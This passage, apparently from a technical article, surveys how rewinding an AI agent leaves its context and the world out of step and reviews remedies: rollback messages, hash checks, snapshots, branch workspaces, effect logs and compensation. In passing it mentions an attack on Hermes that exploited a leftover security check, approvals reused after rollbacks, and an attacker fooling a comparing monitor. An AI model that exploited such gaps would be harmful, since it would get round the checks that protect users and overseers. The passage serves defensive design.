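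The agent never connected this with the towel in its hand. Instead, the memory gained four entries listing the cloth among the objects the agent couldn't interact with. The fourth of nine rewinds went back far enough to empty the agent's hand, which removed the real obstacle. But the agent immediately picked up the towel again, and the memory continued to steer it away from the cloth. The agent ran out of steps without completing the task.

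The reviewer had instructions to suspect the agent's own state first when an action has no effect. The entries about the cloth didn't follow those instructions, so notes can be bad even when the rules for writing them are good.

A note can also be too vague to change anything. In another of their examples, an agent had to make red paper and found a recipe for mixing paper with red paint. Its first attempt to pick up the paper failed because the simulation didn't recognize the command. After each rewind, the agent had a note to find the correct name or method. It read the recipe 13 times and tried 39 ways of looking at the paper or picking it up, but never tried to mix anything.

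Chen and colleagues found similar patterns on a larger scale in the failed runs they examined. The agent was 18 percentage points more likely to repeat finished work when a summary left out something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in runs where the agent stopped too early (56.7%) than in runs where it used up its steps (46.0%). These are correlations within failed runs, so they don't prove that the summaries caused the errors, but a bad summary could plausibly cause either one.

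A longer note can make an agent's work worse. *ContinuityBench*, a 2026 framework for testing how agents resume interrupted tasks, compared a structured summary with the same summary plus the full list of earlier actions. Agents did better with the summary alone in 11 of 18 settings. The extra detail sometimes influenced them too strongly.

The note still has to contain the particular facts the agent will need. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) found in a small simulated trial that a note could replace the full history only if it listed those facts. An agent writing a general summary has to guess which facts it will need. The choice is easier just before a rewind, because the agent knows where it is going back to and which mistake to avoid.

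## How can the agent's view and the world be brought back into agreement?

After a rewind, a harness can correct the agent's view of the world, or it can restore more of the world to match that view. Correcting the view is easier, because the agent only needs a message or a second look at a file. Restoring more of the world uses computing time and storage, and a snapshot cannot remove an email already delivered to a customer.

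### Telling the agent what changed

The harness has the information to write a message because it carried out the rewind. It has a list of the files it restored and skipped. Until it deletes the abandoned branch, it also has a log of every shell command and outside call the agent made there. So even a harness that tracks only edits made with its own edit tool could report that the agent ran a command on the shop's database in step (d) and emailed a customer in step (e).

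The right message depends on the rewind. After a files-only rewind, the agent needs to know that `prices.py` contains 0.20 again, and after a conversation-only rewind, that it contains 0.25. After a joint rewind, the file needs no comment, but the column and the email do. (A rewind memory carries lessons from the abandoned branch, whereas this message describes the present. One text can do both.)

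*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that provides such a message after every rollback. The system restores files, running programs and a remote database but keeps the whole conversation. It then gives the harness a text to add at the end of the context, one of the places that *Give The Agent Context About Reversions (undos)* suggests. The text states that a rollback has taken place, describes the restored state, and reports how earlier attempts from that point turned out.

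The researchers let agents use these rollbacks in three games. Within 100 steps, an agent with Planarian scored 15 times as much as a plain agent in Mario, and 1.4 times as much in Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft. They didn't test rollbacks without the message, so the scores don't show how much the message contributed. Taking snapshots without ever using them also raised the score, possibly by changing the timing of the game, so some of the gain didn't come from rolling back.

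The changed-file experiments described earlier are better evidence. They suggest that a harness should quote the restored line, `TAX = 0.20`, instead of only naming `prices.py`.

Among current products, Claude Code's notes about changed files and Cursor's list of manual edits come closest to such a message. The Claude Agent SDK can restore files without changing the conversation, but Anthropic's documentation of that function doesn't mention a message to the model. A developer can add one to the next prompt.

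The agent can still ignore the message, as it sometimes does with Cursor's list and mostly did with the reminder in the clinic experiment.

### Making the agent look again

A stricter harness can block an outdated edit even if the agent doesn't notice that the file has changed. With the modification-time check that Southbridge Research published, an agent that tried to save its old version over the restored `prices.py` would get an error and have to read the file before saving.

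A modification time is a rough guide because it changes whenever someone saves the file, even with the same contents. A hash is more exact. This is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from the contents, and with a good method two different texts practically never share one. When the agent reads a resource $R$ at step $i$ and sees $o_i$, the harness can store the hash $H(o_i)$ beside the reading. At a later step $j$, the reading is stale if

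$$H(o_i) \neq H(\text{read}_j(R))$$

The harness has to rewind its record of the file versions the agent has seen together with the conversation. This happens automatically if it stores each file's hash beside the reading it belongs to. Suppose it instead keeps a separate list of the latest version of each file that the agent has seen. After step (b), the entry for `prices.py` is the version with 0.25. If the owner then rewinds only the conversation, the list still matches the disk, so the harness allows the edit, although the agent's context contains only the old reading of 0.20.

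Hashes can also show when a verdict is outdated. If the harness stores a hash of the tested files with each passing result, the hash will no longer match after a files-only rewind changes those files. The harness can then mark the result as outdated before the agent publishes anything. This could have stopped the attack on Hermes that relied on a leftover security check. But a hash of the whole folder would change even when someone corrects a typo in the instructions, so the harness would discard many valid results unless it recorded which files each test used.

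Shah and Kathrotia built wrappers that store a hash with every observation. At a rollback, the wrappers check that the snapshots of the files, conversation and memory belong with the model server's cache. They also count how often the agent has used each approval, in a store that a rewind doesn't affect. Recording an observation took a median of 16 microseconds, and recording a rollback took about 15.

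They tested the wrappers on 240 runs, half of which contained a planted fault such as an approval reused after a rollback. The software found 98.3% of the faults from the full records, with no false alarms, compared with 16.7% from a log of tool calls alone. The researchers planted the kinds of fault their records were designed to catch, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary use. The test also didn't measure whether an agent did better work after the software found a fault.

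A harness can also check the restored state before the agent continues. In their experiments on repairing mistakes, Dokme and colleagues compared tool outputs, database values or hashes with the recorded ones after each restore, and let the model act only if they matched. In a product, the message to the agent should include any differences the check finds.

Looking again takes time and tokens. A typical step in the terminal tasks recorded for the Crab paper took 3.34 seconds, so one extra reading adds little delay. Rereading fifty files takes much more time and fills the context that the user may have rewound to clear. If the agent compares hashes, it has to reread only what has changed.

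The harness has to compare the hashes right after the rewind to prevent errors that happen without a file edit. A check that runs only on edits wouldn't stop the agent from telling the owner the rate is 20%, or from putting that figure in an email.

### Restoring files and programs together

The more state a harness restores, the fewer differences between the conversation and the world it has to explain to the agent. But copying a whole machine after every step is slow and usually unnecessary, because most steps change nothing.

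In the Crab paper, Wu and colleagues reduce the cost by copying only what has changed:

1. Crab sits between the agent and the model's server. When the agent sends the model a new request, its tools have finished, so Crab can treat this as the end of a step.
2. A monitor reports whether files, running programs, both or neither have changed since the last checkpoint.
3. Crab copies the changed parts while the model is still writing its reply. If the reply arrives first, Crab holds it back until the copy is complete.

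Crab needs the monitor because a tool call often doesn't show what it will do. Shell commands made up 60.4% of the calls in the recorded terminal tasks, and a command that runs a script may rewrite ten files or only print a line. The monitor missed no changes in the 2,063 steps that the researchers labeled by hand.

They then crashed each sandbox once at a random moment. When only the conversation survived, 8% to 13% of the terminal tasks ended correctly. With Crab, all of them did, and the tasks took at most 1.9% longer than in runs without a crash. Copying the whole machine at every step was just as reliable, but with 96 sandboxes on one server, tasks took up to 3.78 times as long.

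Those tests replayed recorded actions. A separate test on 50 tasks compared replayed actions with a live model that could react to what it found after the crash.

| What survived the crash | Tasks solved with replayed actions | Tasks solved with a live model |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |

The live model helped when nearly everything was missing but did worse when only the running programs were missing. Wu and colleagues suggest that the agent noticed the gap and took corrective steps that increased the difference from the original run. This was one model on one set of tasks, but it suggests that letting the agent look around and repair things is a poor substitute for a full restore.

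*DeltaBox* describes a system for agents that try many alternatives and go back often. It stores files in layers. To make a checkpoint, it freezes the top layer and puts an empty one above it for new changes, and to go back, it switches to the old set of layers. For running programs, it keeps a frozen copy in memory and starts a new process from that copy. The researchers measured the average time per operation on code repair tasks:

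| Method | Making a checkpoint | Going back |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| E2B, on the researchers' own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox, a similar product | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating earlier actions | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

DeltaBox does its checkpoint work while the model is generating text, so the agent doesn't have to wait. A person who rewinds twice a day will hardly notice the difference between 2 and 425 milliseconds. But when an agent explored dozens of branches, saving and restoring took more than 40% of the running time with E2B and CubeSandbox, but 1% to 2% with DeltaBox.

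DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) presents a common interface for developers who don't want to tie an agent to one of these systems. A framework can add branching once and later swap the snapshot system behind the interface.

A fast snapshot can still be incomplete. DeltaBox leaves out files outside the task's own folder and everything on other computers. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues warn that broader checkpoints don't guarantee safe recovery, partly because some designs still restore components separately. A program that DeltaBox restores continues "entirely unaware of the rollback". If the agent's conversation is rewound too and nobody adds a note, the agent will tend to repeat its mistake, as AgentRewind's agent probably did.

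Restoring a whole folder can also erase a person's work. AgentRewind removes every file created since the checkpoint. This clears the agent's leftover files, but it would also delete an invoice template that the shop's owner had just saved in the same folder. Saving the current state before restoring, as Hermes does, is a better compromise than skipping every file the owner has edited.

### A separate workspace for each branch

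The owner's edits are safer if the agent doesn't work in the owner's folder. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes giving each branch its own view of the project. All branches start from the same files, and the system copies a file only when a branch changes it. Changes made in one branch aren't visible in the others.

When a branch succeeds, the system commits it by applying its changes to the original folder in one operation. All the other branches then become invalid, because they started from files that have since changed. The original folder is read-only while the branches exist, which prevents the owner's edits from conflicting with them but means the owner has to wait to edit the files.

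This solves the problem of the two chats that set different tax rates. The 25% chat and the 22% chat would each have their own `prices.py` that matches their context. If the owner commits the 25% branch, the system won't let the other chat overwrite it with 0.22.

The design suits competing attempts, but not agents that share a job. If one agent adds a tax-free category to `prices.py` and another adds a discount, the owner wants both changes, but whichever branch commits first invalidates the other. Wang and Zheng leave merging for future work.

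The file system, BranchFS, has been built. It created a branch in about 0.3 milliseconds for projects of 100 to 10,000 files, and committed a megabyte of changes in about 2 milliseconds. The part that would keep the branches' running programs apart had not yet been built. The tests measured speed, not whether agents made fewer mistakes. The system does not cover emails or other network traffic, so two chats working in separate branches could still email the same customer.

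### Handling effects outside the checkpoint

A developer can deal with such effects by logging them, delaying them until the user accepts the work, or taking another action to make up for them.

In ACRFence, the design that Zheng and colleagues propose, the log sits between the agent and its tools. It records every action that can't be undone, with its details and the branch it came from. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that change from one attempt to the next, such as reference numbers, and looks at those that express a purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. There are three possible results:

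- If the call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded response and doesn't run the call.
- If it means something different, ACRFence blocks it, shows the agent the earlier entry, and requires the agent to declare a new branch.
- If it reuses an approval that the agent has already spent, ACRFence informs the agent before the call goes out.

This would have caught the duplicate bank transfers that the same researchers produced, because the payee and amount were the same although the reference number differed. But they haven't built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the comparing model could make mistakes or that an attacker could deceive it. A mistake could be hard to notice. If the model mistook the shop's correction email for a repeat of the first one, the agent would receive the old confirmation and report success, and the customer would never get the correction.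 Khan's REMIT takes a related approach inside a framework's runtime.

*Atomix* (2026) offers a way to delay effects. Its software groups related actions into a transaction and records what the agent read and what it might change. Each alternative branch runs as its own transaction. When a controller chooses a branch, that branch's transaction commits and the others abort. An action can have a release step, which lets the system hold the action back until its transaction commits, or a compensation step, which makes up for an action that has already happened.

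If the shop's email waited in this way, the owner could rewind as often as necessary before accepting the work, and no customer would receive a wrong price. But the agent can't learn from an action that hasn't happened. It can't read a customer's reply to an email that is still waiting, or find out that the bank would have refused a payment. Someone also has to decide when the work is final, and rewinding after that causes the same problem as if the actions had never been held back.

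Once an action has happened, the remaining option is to compensate for it, for example with a refund or a second email. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies this to groups of agents carrying out a shared plan. It builds on the saga pattern from database research, which pairs each step with another that reverses it. If a later step fails, the system runs the reversing steps.

Guo and colleagues built compensation into Planarian for databases. The agent's requests pass through a program that handles each one as follows:

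1. It saves the rows that the request is about to change.
2. It runs the request.
3. It records which rows the request affected.

The database treats all three steps as a single operation, so either all of them take effect or none do. To roll back, Planarian works through its records from newest to oldest, restoring the saved rows and deleting the added ones. It rejects any request it couldn't reverse.

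On 50 database tasks, Planarian increased the running time by 3%, including the time to take a snapshot after every request. The researchers replayed recorded requests, so the test measured the added time but not how well agents recover. They have built compensation only for SQL, the standard database language.

The method also assumes that nobody else changes the same data. If a colleague corrects a row after the agent has changed it, restoring the saved row erases the correction, just as restoring a folder can erase the owner's edits.

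Compensation adds a second action without erasing the first. After a refund, the bank statement shows two payments, and after a correction, the customer has still read the first email and may have acted on it. A refund is also an external effect. If the owner rewinds the conversation to a point before the refund, the agent may issue it again.

### The remedies in the shop

Suppose the owner rewinds to just before step (b) because 25% was a mistake. The table shows what each remedy would achieve on its own.

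| Remedy | What it puts right | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Message after the rewind | The agent has the current rate and a list of what remains | The agent may ignore it, and the column and the email are still there |
| Version checks | The agent can't save over `prices.py` from an old reading or rely on an outdated test | The agent doesn't know about the column or the email |
| Snapshot of the machine, with the conversation | The file, a local database and the running website all go back | The email remains, and the owner may lose later edits |
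| Log of effects | The agent doesn't send the same email twice | The customer still has the wrong price |
| Delayed email | The customer never gets the wrong price | No help if the owner had already accepted the work |
| Compensation | The customer gets a correction | The customer has already seen the wrong price |

ACRFence would consult the log only when the agent makes a new call, a weakness the table doesn't show. If the owner rewinds and moves on to other work, the agent never tries to send another email, so the log isn't checked and the agent isn't told about the first one. To prevent this, the harness would have to read the log when the owner rewinds and mention the email in its message to the agent.

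A careful harness could therefore combine several of these remedies. It would save the present folder in case the owner wants something back, restore the files and programs together with the conversation, and compare hashes to check that the restore worked. Then it would use the log to write a message explaining that a customer has an email with a price based on 25%, and that the rate is now 20%. The agent could offer to send a correction, and the owner could decide whether the customer needs one.
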